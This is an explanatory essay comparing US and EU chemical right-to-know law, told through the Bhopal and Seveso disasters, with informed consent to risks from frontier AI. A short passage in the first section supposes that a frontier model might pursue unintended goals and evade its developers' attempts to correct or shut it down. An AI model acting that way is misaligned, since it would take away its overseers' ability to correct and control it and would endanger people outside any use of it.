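# Chemical right-to-know laws and informed consent to the risks of frontier AI

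## Bhopal, the right to know and informed consent

In the law on industrial hazards, a right to know is the public's legal right to hazard information that a company or an authority holds. People who live near chemical plants have this right in the United States under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA). In the European Union they have it under the Seveso directives of 1982, 1996 and 2012, named after an Italian town where a chemical accident happened in 1976. Informed consent, a concept from medicine and research ethics, is permission that a person gives freely after hearing of a risk and understanding it, while still able to refuse. Both ideas are relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the companies that build these models know much more about their dangers than the people who would be harmed.

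In *What is EPCRA?*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) traces the concerns behind EPCRA to the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India.

### The leak of 2–3 December 1984

Union Carbide India Limited, 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide Corporation, ran a pesticide plant in the north of Bhopal, a city of about a million people. The plant made an insecticide from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very toxic liquid. Indian government scientists later found that it had stored about 90 tonnes of MIC while processing only three or four tonnes a day, according to Amnesty International's investigation of the disaster, *Clouds of injustice* (2004). The Indian subsidiary had wanted small containers. The parent company insisted on bulk tanks, though large German and Japanese chemical firms would not store MIC that way, as *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes.

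On the night of 2 December, water got into one of the tanks. Workers blamed a pipe-washing job and leaking valves. Union Carbide later blamed sabotage by an employee it has never named, but has produced no specific evidence for this in court. About a tonne of water mixed with some forty tonnes of MIC, and the mixture heated up until a safety valve gave way. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton 2005), a public health review, reports that three systems that should have contained the gas were out of use. Staff had switched off the scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, three weeks before. They had drained the coolant from the refrigeration unit to use elsewhere in the plant. The flare, which burns gas off, had been out of action for three months. Union Carbide estimated that about 24.5 tonnes of MIC escaped, along with 11.8 tonnes of other chemicals from the reaction.

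The plant superintendent learned of the release at about 12.20 am. An operator set off the factory siren some time after 12.50, but it dropped to a muted tone within minutes, and the loud siren did not sound continuously until around 2 am. By then a police officer on patrol had already met crowds fleeing with burning eyes. A city magistrate telephoned the works manager at home. The manager knew of no leak and suggested that people wash their eyes with water. The district's chief administrator did not get the name of the gas from the plant superintendent until about 3.40 am, and the magistrate remembered that it took "great difficulty" to get it.

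Nobody knows how many people died. Estimates run from about 3,000 to more than 22,000, and much of the spread comes from what each one includes. The Supreme Court of India recalled in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) that the judges who approved Union Carbide's $470 million settlement in 1989 had worked from the lowest figure, roughly 3,000 deaths. Broughton gives at least 3,800 immediate deaths. The EPA also uses 3,800 in its *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years (Text Version)*, although its page explaining the Act mentions only more than 2,000 people killed or severely injured.

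The Indian government bases its Bhopal death toll on successful compensation claims. *Compensation to Bhopal Gas Victims* (2010), a minister's written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, reported 5,295 claims accepted as deaths. The claims office had paid another 10,047 death claims as injuries. Families had registered 22,149 death claims by May 2003, according to an earlier parliamentary answer. Survivors' groups object that the 5,295 leaves out everyone who died after 1997, The Week (2022) reported. The New Indian Express's *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) gave a minimum of 5,479 deaths.

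Amnesty International based its estimate of 7,000 to 10,000 deaths in the first three days on accounts from people who had handled the dead, including a municipal truck driver, gravediggers and merchants who supplied cloth for shrouds. For later deaths, it compared mortality in the affected areas with control groups and concluded that the gas had killed at least 15,000 more people between 1985 and 2003. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) puts the total at 22,000 or more. Both methods are rough, and the government medical study behind the second estimate stopped abruptly in 1993, so the figures for the last ten years must be extrapolated. But the official count is clearly biased downward, because some families had no survivors to file a claim and people who fled the city and died elsewhere were not counted. The true number is probably well above 5,295.

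### What residents, doctors and officials did not know

Union Carbide's own chemicals manual, from which Amnesty International printed extracts, set the limit for a working day's exposure to MIC at 0.02 parts per million. It said that people notice no smell and shed no tears even at 0.4, twenty times the limit. The manual classed MIC as a poison by inhalation and gave it the company's highest health-hazard rating. Amnesty International found that a confidential company report had already called it a poison to humans in December 1974. The families in Jai Prakash Nagar, a poor settlement across the road from the factory, had none of this information and no emergency plan. Puna Bai, a mother of three who lived there, remembered that her husband heard screams and opened the door, and what looked like smoke came in. As people fled, some ran into thicker gas.

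The hospitals filled within hours, and doctors, who did not know what they were treating, could do little beyond easing symptoms. Jackson Browning, Union Carbide's director of health, safety and environmental affairs, called the gas "nothing more than a potent tear gas", although the company's safety sheet listed fatal fluid in the lungs as a possible effect of exposure.

Whether the cloud also contained cyanide mattered for treatment. Some of the dead had the cherry-red blood and organs typical of cyanide poisoning, and Broughton reports that many patients improved on sodium thiosulfate, which works against cyanide but not MIC. Union Carbide first recommended the drug, then withdrew the advice and denied that the cloud had contained any cyanide. Researchers have disagreed since about whether it did. The company has still not named the reaction products, though doing so would help settle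 the question.

On the night of the disaster, officials understood as little as anyone, but they already knew that the plant handled hazardous substances. Broughton writes that the local government was aware of safety problems and held back for fear of losing a large employer. Amnesty International found no evidence that the state or central government had taken adequate steps to assess the danger to the neighbourhood. Government therefore held some of the information that residents lacked, and a right to know that covered only companies would not have reached it.

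Warnings about the Bhopal plant came from several sources. In May 1982, a team of Union Carbide technicians from the United States surveyed the plant and listed at least ten major hazards, including a possible release of toxic material from the MIC unit and storage area. In March 1983, a local lawyer, Shahnawaz Khan, threatened legal action over the storage of dangerous substances. In June 1984, the journalist Raj Kumar Keswani published an article in *Jansatta*, a leading Hindi newspaper, warning in the headline that Bhopal was on the brink of a disaster. The plant's union complained about pollution and exposure that August. In September, a company survey of a sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, warned that a runaway reaction could start in an MIC tank and that the response might come too late to save the tank. Amnesty International knows of no evidence that anyone passed this survey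 on to Bhopal.

Keswani's article makes it harder to blame the harm on secrecy alone. A resident who read *Jansatta* could have learned six months before the disaster that someone thought the plant was dangerous. But that resident had no right to see the company's own list of hazards, which would have helped them judge whether Keswani was exaggerating.

### From Bhopal to an American law

American campaigners were demanding information about chemical hazards before the Bhopal disaster. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, a law journal article on EPCRA, describes a strong grassroots movement that had already won numerous state and local laws informing workers and communities about these hazards. Federal workplace rules also gave employees access to data sheets on the substances they handled, but no comprehensive national programme informed people living near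 the plants. The EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* presents Bhopal, rightly, it seems, as having strengthened demands that workers and communities in several states were already making. The disaster brought the movement national attention, and Wolf thinks it finally pushed Congress to act.

On 11 August 1985 there was a second leak, at the Institute plant, which also made MIC. On paper, the plant was far safer than the one at Bhopal. Its refrigeration ran constantly, computers monitored the instruments, and a four-stage emergency plan linked it to the police, river and rail traffic and local radio. The leak released a cloud of methylene chloride and aldicarb oxime, chemicals used to make another pesticide. The EPA records six injured workers and more than a hundred residents sent to hospital. According to Wolf, Union Carbide's officials did not alert the local authorities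 because they did not believe the gas would leave the site. Once again, the authorities were confused about which substance they were dealing with.

The emergency plan was of little use while the people who knew about the leak kept it to themselves. Afterwards the company published the name and quantity of each reaction product, including one that amounted to only seven pounds. Amnesty International contrasts that list with Union Carbide's silence about what was in the Bhopal cloud, and there is no obvious technical reason for the difference.

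Such releases were not rare. In 1985 the EPA counted more than 6,900 toxic chemical incidents in the United States over the previous five years, with 135 deaths and nearly 1,500 injuries. In June of that year, before the Institute leak, the agency had set up a voluntary programme to raise awareness of chemical hazards and help states and towns plan for accidents. Congress went further by adding EPCRA to a revision, already under way, of the Superfund law on toxic waste clean-up. Industry and the Reagan administration's EPA strongly opposed the right-to-know provisions, but the Act became law on 17 October 1986. It requires facilities to report hazardous chemicals that they store and release, and it opens much of that information to the public.

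### Informed consent

EPCRA gives people information about a plant, but it does not require the operator to get their permission, which is central to consent. Writers on medical ethics usually divide informed consent into disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation, and they assume that the person deciding is a competent adult.

When a surgeon proposes to remove a woman's gallbladder, disclosure means telling her what the operation involves, that it occasionally damages the bile duct, and what is likely to happen if she waits. She has understood if she could explain in her own words what a damaged duct would mean for her. Her decision is voluntary if nobody is pressuring her and she can refuse without losing her doctor's care. She authorises the operation by telling the surgeon to go ahead, and the surgeon may not operate until she does. A signature on a form proves little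 by itself. If she signed a form in a language she cannot read, the hospital has disclosed the risk, but she has not given informed consent.

A right to know provides only disclosure. Suppose a law had made Union Carbide deliver the relevant pages of its manual to every house in Jai Prakash Nagar in 1983. Many residents would have needed someone to explain what parts per million are, or to read the pages aloud. Most could not have afforded to move away, since Indian medical researchers placed between 68% and 86% of the people in the worst-hit area in a "very depressed socio-economic class". The law would also not have given them a say in whether the tank stayed.

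The pages would still have been useful. Doctors could have looked up what MIC does to the lungs, the city could have planned an evacuation, and Keswani's readers would have had good reason to take him seriously. This might have saved thousands of lives, but it would not have meant that residents had consented to the risk.

Frontier AI raises the same problem. Developers build frontier models by training very large neural networks on text, images and computer code. The models can write software, answer scientific questions and, when they run as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. California and New York law define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations.

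The risks at issue are those to people other than the user. A model might help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, or attack the computer systems that run hospitals and power grids. It might also pursue goals its developers did not intend, and evade their attempts to correct it or shut it down. People disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, including detailed safety test results, records of models misbehaving inside the company, and the security arrangements that protect models from theft.

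Developers treat much of this material as confidential business information, and some of it would be useful to an attacker. People who live beside a chemical plant can at least see it, whereas a frontier model could harm people who have never used it or heard of the company that made it. Anyone who argues that the public can consent to risks whose details are proprietary has to explain who may receive the information on the public's behalf, and why it is enough for them to know. Those who think such consent is impossible have to say how much companies would need to publish, and whether people who had read all of it would then be able to refuse.

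## What US law makes chemical plants disclose

A chemical plant must submit its first EPCRA report within 60 days of bringing a threshold amount of a listed chemical on site. Its last report on a year's operations can be due 18 months after that year began. The reports go to several offices, and neighbours can read most of them. The exceptions are mainly what a plant tells officials by telephone or in answer to a planner's questions.

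### Emergency planning (sections 301–303)

EPCRA first created bodies to receive the reports. Each governor had to appoint a state emergency response commission, which divided the state into districts and appointed a local emergency planning committee for each. *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know*, the Act's text in the U.S. Code, requires each committee to include elected officials, police, firefighters, hospital and transport staff, journalists, community groups and people from the plants. Each committee must hold public meetings about its emergency plan and respond to comments. A resident who thinks plant managers dominate the committee can petition the state commission to change the membership.

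The planning rules apply to a plant that holds an extremely hazardous substance at or above a set amount, called the threshold planning quantity. Congress adopted a list of substances that the EPA had published in November 1985, less than a year after Bhopal. The agency may revise the list, taking into account how toxic, volatile, reactive or flammable a chemical is and how easily it spreads. *Emergency Planning and Notification*, in the government's online copy of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the current thresholds. The threshold is 10 pounds for phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War; 100 pounds for chlorine; 500 for ammonia and for MIC, the Bhopal chemical; and 10,000 for acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics. The operator has to add up all of a chemical on the site, so splitting a stock into small drums does not avoid the duty. The total includes any mixture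 that is more than 1% the listed chemical. For example, 150 pounds of a mixture with 20% of the chemical adds 30 pounds.

Congress also set a default in case the EPA was slow. If the agency had missed its 30-day deadline for setting thresholds, every substance on the list would have had a threshold of 2 pounds, so industry had good reason to want the thresholds set quickly.

Once the plant exceeds the threshold, it has 60 days to notify the state commission and the local committee, and to name an employee who will work with the planners. It must tell the committee about relevant changes within 30 days. It must also promptly provide any information the committee asks for that is necessary to the emergency plan. This is potentially a wide power, since a committee could ask, for example, how a tank's cooling system works and whether it is switched on.

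The committees had until October 1988 to finish their first plans, and they must review them every year. Each plan must identify the plants, the routes that dangerous chemicals travel, and nearby places, such as hospitals, that face extra risk because of their location. It must also set out how people will detect a leak and how they will identify, warn and evacuate anyone in its path. The state commission reviews each plan and recommends changes, but the Act gives it no power to reject one.

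EPCRA gives neighbours a right to read the finished plan, but not the plant's answers to the committee. To see those, they would have to rely on their state's public records law.

### Leaks (section 304)

Each listed chemical also has a reportable quantity, and a plant that releases that much within 24 hours must give notice immediately. This quantity is 10 pounds for methyl isocyanate and chlorine and 100 pounds for ammonia. A newly listed substance has a reportable quantity of 1 pound until the EPA sets another.

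The duty also covers the Superfund law's much broader list of hazardous substances. The 1985 leak at Institute shows why a second list helps. The cloud contained aldicarb oxime and methylene chloride. Aldicarb oxime is still not on the list of extremely hazardous substances, although the pesticide aldicarb is, but methylene chloride is on the Superfund list.

The operator must notify the local committee's emergency coordinator and the state commission for every area the release is likely to affect, by telephone, by radio or in person. If the chemical is on the Superfund list, the operator must also call the federal National Response Center. The notice must give the chemical's name, the estimated amount, the time and duration of the release, and whether it went into air, water or land. It must also cover known health risks, medical advice for people exposed, precautions such as evacuation,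 and a contact number. The operator gives as much of this as it knows at the time, and may not delay the emergency response to find out the rest.

An American official today should learn the name of the gas in the first call, not hours later as in Bhopal. The argument over cyanide might also have gone differently under US law, because hydrogen cyanide is on the list with the same reportable quantity as MIC. A company that knew it had released more than 10 pounds would have had to report it.

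The operator must also send a written follow-up as soon as practicable, describing the response and updating the health information. The public can read this follow-up, but EPCRA does not require the plant to warn residents directly during the leak. Residents depend on the coordinator to pass on the warning by whatever method the emergency plan provides. Since 2018, state authorities have also had to make sure drinking-water suppliers are told about releases affecting their sources.

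Several kinds of release are exempt, including federally permitted releases and air emissions from animal waste on farms. Continuous, stable releases are subject to lighter reporting requirements. The most awkward exemption is for releases that expose only people on the site, because the operator still makes the first judgement about where the gas will go. However, an operator who made the same mistake as Union Carbide's officials at Institute would now be breaking the law.

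### Data sheets and the Tier II form (sections 311–312)

Plants also have to report on chemicals that never leak. Section 311 gives the community the safety data sheets that workplace rules already gave employees, which describe each hazardous chemical's properties and health effects. Within three months of passing the threshold, the plant must send its sheets, or a list of the chemicals, to the local committee, the state commission and the fire department. It does this once, unless significant new information is discovered. If the plant sent only a list, residents can ask for the sheets.

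The threshold is 10,000 pounds for most hazardous chemicals. For an extremely hazardous substance it is 500 pounds or the threshold planning quantity, whichever is lower.

Section 312 requires the plant to send the same three recipients a yearly inventory, due by 1 March, of the hazardous chemicals it held during the previous calendar year. For each chemical, the Tier II form lists the largest amount on site at any time and the average daily amount, both as ranges, along with how and where the plant stores it. The Act allows a simpler Tier I form, which groups chemicals with similar hazards, but most states require Tier II. The fire department can also inspect the site.

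Anyone can request a plant's Tier II information by writing to the commission or committee, which has 45 days to respond. If neither body has the information and the plant stored more than 10,000 pounds of the chemical, officials must get it from the plant. For smaller amounts, the requester must explain why they need it, and officials may refuse to ask the plant for it.

The inventory has gaps. Schierow (2009), in *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)*, a summary for Congress, lists exemptions for food, household products, hospitals, research laboratories and routine farming. Chemicals in transit are also exempt from all the Act's requirements except release notification, for which a call to 911 is enough. Residents therefore can't use these forms to find out which chemicals pass by on trains, even if the forms list the same chemicals at a nearby factory.

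### The Toxics Release Inventory (section 313)

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) covers what leaves a plant over a year, including routine, legal pollution. A facility files a separate form, usually Form R, for each chemical. According to Schierow, the facility reports how it uses the chemical, the maximum amount on site, how it treats or disposes of waste, and how much it released to air, land and water or transferred elsewhere. It sends the form to the EPA and the state by 1 July of the following year. The EPA puts the data into a national database that anyone can search online.

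A facility has to report to the TRI if it is in a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and either manufactures or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way. The thresholds apply to the amount that passes through a plant rather than the amount in its tanks, so a warehouse could store a great deal of a chemical and have to file only a Tier II form. Plants do not have to install new monitoring equipment. If they have no measurements, they may report reasonable estimates, so some of the figures are much more accurate than others.

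The original law applied only to manufacturers and covered 313 chemicals and chemical categories. The EPA can add a chemical that it reasonably expects to cause cancer, birth defects or other serious chronic illness, or significant damage to the environment. It can also add one whose routine releases could cause acute harm beyond the plant's boundary. Members of the public can petition the agency to add or remove chemicals. By 2009 the EPA had added about 350 entries and removed more than 15. In 1997 it extended the law to seven more industries, including electric utilities and some mines.

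The EPA is still adding chemicals to the list. In February 2026 it announced that it was adding PFHxS-Na, one of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2026) puts the reporting threshold at only 100 pounds and says the first forms are due on 1 July 2027. The agency did not ask for public comment, because Congress had already required the addition.

### Public access, secrecy and enforcement

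Section 324, titled *Public availability of plans, data sheets, forms, and followup notices* in the U.S. Code, gives the general public access to emergency plans, data sheets, chemical lists, inventory forms, TRI forms and written follow-up notices. People can read them during normal working hours at a place that officials designate. Each local emergency planning committee must publish a notice in local newspapers once a year saying where that is. If a plant asks, officials must withhold the exact location of a chemical on its site.

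EPCRA makes the company justify a claim of trade secrecy. Even when a claim succeeds, the only thing the company can withhold is the specific identity of the chemical. It must put a general class or category in its place, and send the EPA the real name with an explanation. The amounts and hazards stay on the public form. Section 322, which PolicyRisk's *Trade secrets* reproduces with a summary, has four conditions, and the company must meet all of them:

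- It has not disclosed the identity beyond a limited group, such as employees, officials and people under a confidentiality agreement, and it takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.
- No other federal or state law requires the identity to be public.
- Disclosure would probably do substantial harm to the company's competitive position.
- Competitors could not readily discover the identity by reverse engineering.

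Anyone can petition the EPA to reject a company's trade secret claim, and a company that makes a frivolous claim faces a penalty. Officials must make a chemical's adverse health effects available even while its name stays secret. Section 322, which allows these claims, does not apply to release notices, so a company cannot use it to avoid naming a chemical that has leaked.

Section 323 gives doctors and nurses further rights. In a medical emergency, the plant must immediately tell the treating doctor or nurse the secret chemical's identity if they need it to diagnose or treat a patient. The plant can ask for a confidentiality agreement afterwards, but cannot make them sign one first. For non-urgent treatment, a health professional must submit a written statement of need and sign the agreement before getting the name. Health professionals who work for local government can also get the name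 to study exposure or protect the community. Doctors in Bhopal had far less to work with. But these rights only help if the company knows what was released, and after a runaway reaction it may not know everything in the cloud.

The maximum penalty for most reporting failures was originally $25,000, often for each day a violation continued, and adjustments for inflation have raised it to about $70,000. Repeated failures to report releases carry penalties up to three times as high. An operator who knowingly and willfully fails to give notice of a release can also go to prison for up to two years on a first conviction. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly disclose a protected trade secret, too.

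Section 326 lets any person sue a plant that has not submitted its data sheets, inventory, TRI form or written follow-up notice. People can also sue the EPA or state authorities for failing to provide a way to see the information. The Supreme Court weakened the right to sue plants in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago steel company had failed to file for years and submitted its overdue forms only after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. The Court held that the group could not bring the case because nothing it asked for would repair the harm from the late filing. A plant that ignores the reporting rules can therefore avoid a private lawsuit by filing everything once somebody notices, though it could still face a government penalty.

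Section 321 of EPCRA does not override state or local laws, so states and towns can require more disclosure. However, states with newer laws requiring data sheets must accept the federal format and put any extra questions on a supplement. California, for instance, generally requires an inventory from businesses that handle at least 55 gallons of a hazardous liquid or 500 pounds of a solid, well below the usual federal threshold.

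### Risk management plans and the changes of 2025–2026

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act went beyond reporting. They require plants with large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances to run an accident prevention programme and send the EPA a risk management plan. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the programme must assess worst-case and other possible releases, include measures to prevent them, and prepare for an emergency. The threshold for MIC is 10,000 pounds, twenty times the amount that triggers emergency planning under EPCRA. Plants must update their plans at least every five years.

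About 11,500 facilities have to file a risk management plan, according to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* on its latest proposal. They include oil refineries, waterworks and food manufacturers as well as chemical plants. The most informative part of the plan for a neighbour is the worst-case scenario, which estimates how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within that distance. Congress restricted public access to these scenarios in 1999.

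In 2024 the EPA strengthened the programme with a rule called *Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention*. Some refineries and chemical plants would have to adopt safer technology where practicable. People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of any covered facility would be able to ask the operator for information about its chemicals, accident history and emergency arrangements, and for a list of certain safety recommendations it had declined. Operators had until 10 May 2027 to start providing this information, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

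The EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed removing much of it. The agency would publish basic chemical hazard information through an online tool. Operators would no longer have to answer requests from neighbours, provide the information in other languages, or reveal which recommendations they had declined. The EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save about $235 million to $242 million a year.

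EPA's proposed rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), justifies the cuts partly by a lack of specific data showing that the current standards reduce accidents. This is a weak argument against the public information duties, which had not yet taken effect and so could not have produced any data. Publishing basic facts online might well be more convenient for residents than writing to each plant. The main loss is the list of declined recommendations, because neighbours could have learned from it what the operator knew it could do and chose not to. The comment period has closed, and in August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

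### A plant with 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate

Suppose a pesticide plant first brings 40 tonnes of MIC on site on 1 February 2026. That is about as much as reacted in the tank at Bhopal. It comes to roughly 88,000 pounds, or 176 times the threshold planning quantity. On 10 September a valve leaks 50 pounds within an hour, five times the reportable quantity, and some of the gas drifts over the fence. The plant has 80 employees and processes well over 25,000 pounds of MIC during the year. It owes these filings on the MIC:

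| Due | Filing | Recipients | What a neighbour can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | Risk management plan | EPA | Most of the plan, with restricted access to the worst-case scenario |
| 2 April 2026 | Planning notice and name of the plant's emergency coordinator | State commission and local committee | No right to the notice under EPCRA, but the public emergency plan must identify the plant |
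| 1 May 2026 | Safety data sheet, or MIC's entry on a list | State commission, local committee and fire department | The data sheet, including health effects |
| 10 September 2026, immediately | Notice of the leak by telephone, radio or in person | Local coordinator, state commission and National Response Center | No right to the call itself under EPCRA |
| As soon as practicable after the leak | Written follow-up notice | Local coordinator and state commission | The full notice |
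| 1 March 2027 | Tier II form | State commission, local committee and fire department | Amounts in ranges and type of storage, plus the location unless the plant asks officials to withhold it |
| 1 July 2027 | TRI form | EPA and the state | The year's releases and transfers, online |

If the leak injured anyone off site or forced people to evacuate, the plant would also have to add it to the accident history in its risk management plan within six months. The plant would have to tell the committee within 30 days about any change that matters for the emergency plan, such as moving the MIC to another tank.

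A neighbour who went to the committee's office in June 2026 could read that MIC is deadly and look up the evacuation route, if the committee had updated its plan. The Tier II form, which gives the amount stored, would not be due for another nine months. It would probably put the maximum between 75,000 and 99,999 pounds, which is precise enough to show that the plant stores a large amount. The written notice would give the best account of the leak. The TRI might give only a range of 11 to 499 pounds, which a plant can use to report a release of this size.

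No EPCRA form requires a plant to report whether its safety equipment works. An accurate Tier II form for the Bhopal plant could have left out the three safety systems that were out of use. An American committee could ask about such equipment, and a plant that switched off its scrubber would arguably have to report that as a relevant change. But the committee would need to know what to ask, and its members are mostly local officials and volunteers. EPCRA also would not have given the public access to Union Carbide's 1982 survey of the Bhopal plant.

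### No limit and no veto

EPCRA doesn't limit how much MIC a plant may store or how close to houses it may store it, so a plant can file every EPCRA form correctly and still be extremely dangerous. The 500-pound planning threshold determines only who must take part in planning. Other laws provide some protection. Zoning rules can keep a factory away from homes, pollution permits can cap routine emissions, and the Clean Air Act requires accident prevention.

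At the public meetings, residents can question the people who write the emergency plan. They can use what they learn to lobby the company, vote out a mayor or, if they can afford it, move house. But even if every resident at a meeting objected to the 40-tonne tank, the plant could keep it, though the committee could record their objections and improve the evacuation route.

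## What the EU's Seveso directives require

European law on major chemical accidents began with a leak in northern Italy, eight years before Bhopal. On 10 July 1976, a safety disc burst on a reactor at the ICMESA plant in Meda, near Milan. A dense white cloud escaped for about twenty minutes, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. The plant made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides and fungicides, and belonged to Givaudan, a Swiss subsidiary of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The overheated reaction had also produced TCDD, an extremely toxic and persistent dioxin, which contaminated the neighbouring town of Seveso.

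A chronology in the United Nations University's *A moral paradox* shows that the public did not learn the name of the poison for ten days. On Sunday, ICMESA's managers told local authorities that a cloud of herbicide had escaped and might contain other toxic substances. By Wednesday, children had skin symptoms and small animals were dying. That day, by Roche's own account, Givaudan's technical director told his counterpart at ICMESA that samples contained dioxin. Two days later, ICMESA's managers told a meeting at the town hall that they did not know what the substance was.

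Givaudan informed the local authorities on 19 July and the public on 20 July. The mayor of Seveso first heard from a television journalist that dioxin might be involved. Soldiers helped evacuate 225 people on 26 July, and the total reached 730 by the end of the month. About 3,300 animals died, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands more.

An international committee reported in 1984 that it had found no effect on people except 193 cases of chloracne, a skin disease that can leave permanent scars. A later study, *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, reports that about 37,000 residents were affected and lists long-term cancer, cardiovascular and hormonal effects. ANSA (2026) reported that Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, spoke of serious "reticences" and cover-ups at the fiftieth-anniversary ceremony in July 2026.

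### From safety leaflets to a say in planning

The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in June 1982, more than two years before Bhopal. Article 8 required governments to make sure that people an accident might harm knew about the safety measures and how to behave. According to the United Nations University study, it rests on an assumption that openness by firms and authorities is good for safety.

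The study then considers what would have happened if the directive had already been in force in 1976. Dioxin would probably have been discovered sooner, and the evacuation would have been faster. But a company that had complied with every rule might have cited its compliance to contest liability, whereas ICMESA's owners accepted blame and offered compensation unusually quickly, which helped the town recover. Regulation does carry this risk, but Union Carbide blamed a saboteur for Bhopal even though it had no such rules to cite in its defense.

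The Community amended the directive in 1987 and 1988, after Bhopal and a 1986 warehouse fire at Schweizerhalle in Switzerland that poisoned the Rhine. The 1988 amendment required that neighbours receive safety information without asking for it, and added an annex listing what that information must contain. A second directive, in 1996, opened operators' safety reports to the public. It also let people comment on emergency plans and on the siting of the most hazardous plants.

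The Aarhus Convention of 1998 turned these scattered duties into general principles. This United Nations treaty for the European region gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions, and to go to court over both. The EU approved it in 2005. The preamble to *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the Seveso law now in force, cites the convention as a reason to improve public information. The directive required basic facts about every covered site to be put online and added a right of access to the courts.

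### Two tiers and a safety report

The directive applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. It divides these sites into a lower tier and an upper tier, which has stricter duties. It does not cover military sites, transport, pipelines or most mining. Its list of thresholds covers 48 named substances, plus broader categories such as explosives and flammable gases. A site enters the lower tier at 10 tonnes of chlorine and the upper tier at 25.

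These thresholds can be much higher than the American ones. A site needs about 220 times as much chlorine to fall under the directive as to trigger emergency planning under EPCRA, so the directive doesn't cover many smaller stocks that must be reported to American planners. The EU is slightly stricter on MIC, the chemical released at Bhopal, with a threshold of 150 kilograms (about 330 pounds) compared with 500 pounds under EPCRA.

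The EU also adds up different chemicals with similar hazards, counting each as a percentage of its threshold. For example, a site might hold 15 tonnes of chlorine, 60% of the upper-tier threshold for chlorine, and 100 tonnes of ammonia, 50% of the threshold for ammonia. The total is 110%, so the site is in the upper tier although neither chemical would put it there alone.

Operators must also count substances that a runaway reaction could foreseeably produce, as happened at Seveso. The threshold for dioxins is 1 kilogram, and the usual estimate of the dioxin released at Seveso is 200 to 300 grams. So the dioxin alone might not have brought ICMESA under today's law, though its other chemicals could have.

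The operator of every covered site must notify the authorities of its substances and their quantities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report, in which they identify possible accidents and demonstrate that they have taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit the damage. They must also show that the design, operation and maintenance of their equipment are adequately safe and reliable. They must review the report at least every five years and after any major accident.

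For a new plant, the authority must examine the report and send the operator its conclusions before construction or operation begins. It must prohibit a site from operating if the safety measures are seriously deficient, and it may do so if the operator fails to submit the required documents on time. EPCRA gives no comparable power to the local committees and state commissions that receive its reports.

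Inspectors visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Among other things, they check that the safety report matches actual conditions. An inspector comparing such a report with the plant at Bhopal should have noticed that the flare was out of action. But an annual visit could easily have missed that the scrubber was off, because staff had switched it off only three weeks before the leak.

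### The same 40 tonnes in Europe

The upper-tier threshold for MIC is 150 kilograms, and there is no lower tier, so any EU site with that amount or more has the full set of duties. The pesticide plant's 40 tonnes would be about 267 times the threshold.

Article 15, *Public consultation and participation in decision-making*, gives neighbours their first say before the plant is built. The authority must announce the project early and explain where to find the relevant information and how to comment. It must also give the people concerned, including qualifying environmental organisations, access to the main reports and advice it has received. They can comment before the decision, and the authority must take due account of the results of the consultation. It must then publish its decision, the reasons, the results of the consultation and an explanation of how it used them.

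The same procedure applies if the operator later wants to make a significant change that affects land-use planning, such as building much larger tanks. It also applies to new housing or roads near the plant that could make an accident more likely or more harmful. Planners must take account of the long-term need for safe distances between hazardous sites and homes. That requirement might have mattered in Jai Prakash Nagar, across the road from the Bhopal factory. But Article 15 gives neighbours no right to a fresh consultation about a plant that carries on as before, even if they learn something alarming about it.

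The public must also have an early opportunity to comment on the external emergency plan, which covers what happens outside the site. The authorities have up to two years to write the plan after receiving the necessary information from the operator, so a new plant could start operating before the plan exists. The authority may also decide that a site needs no external plan. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, points out in *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards*, a discussion paper for inspectors, that the authority does not have to tell the public about such a decision.

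At least every five years, everyone whom a major accident is likely to affect must receive clear information without asking. Schools, hospitals and other public buildings must receive it too. Annex V, *Items of information to the public*, sets the minimum content. For the MIC plant, neighbours would learn:

- who runs the site, what it does, and which dangerous substances could cause a major accident
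- the main types of accident, their possible effects on health and the environment, and the measures to control them
- how they would hear a warning, what they should do, and how the emergency services would respond
- when inspectors last visited and where to find out more

The plant would have to describe the dangers of MIC in simple terms. ECHA's *Medical Devices Regulation*, a list of hazardous substances from the EU's chemicals agency, classes it as acutely toxic, highly flammable and a respiratory sensitiser, meaning it can cause asthma-like reactions. Annex V does not require the leaflet to give the quantity, so a family could know that the plant uses MIC without knowing whether it has 200 kilograms or 40 tonnes. The public can look up a shorter set of facts about a lower-tier site online, but the directive does not require anyone to send them out.

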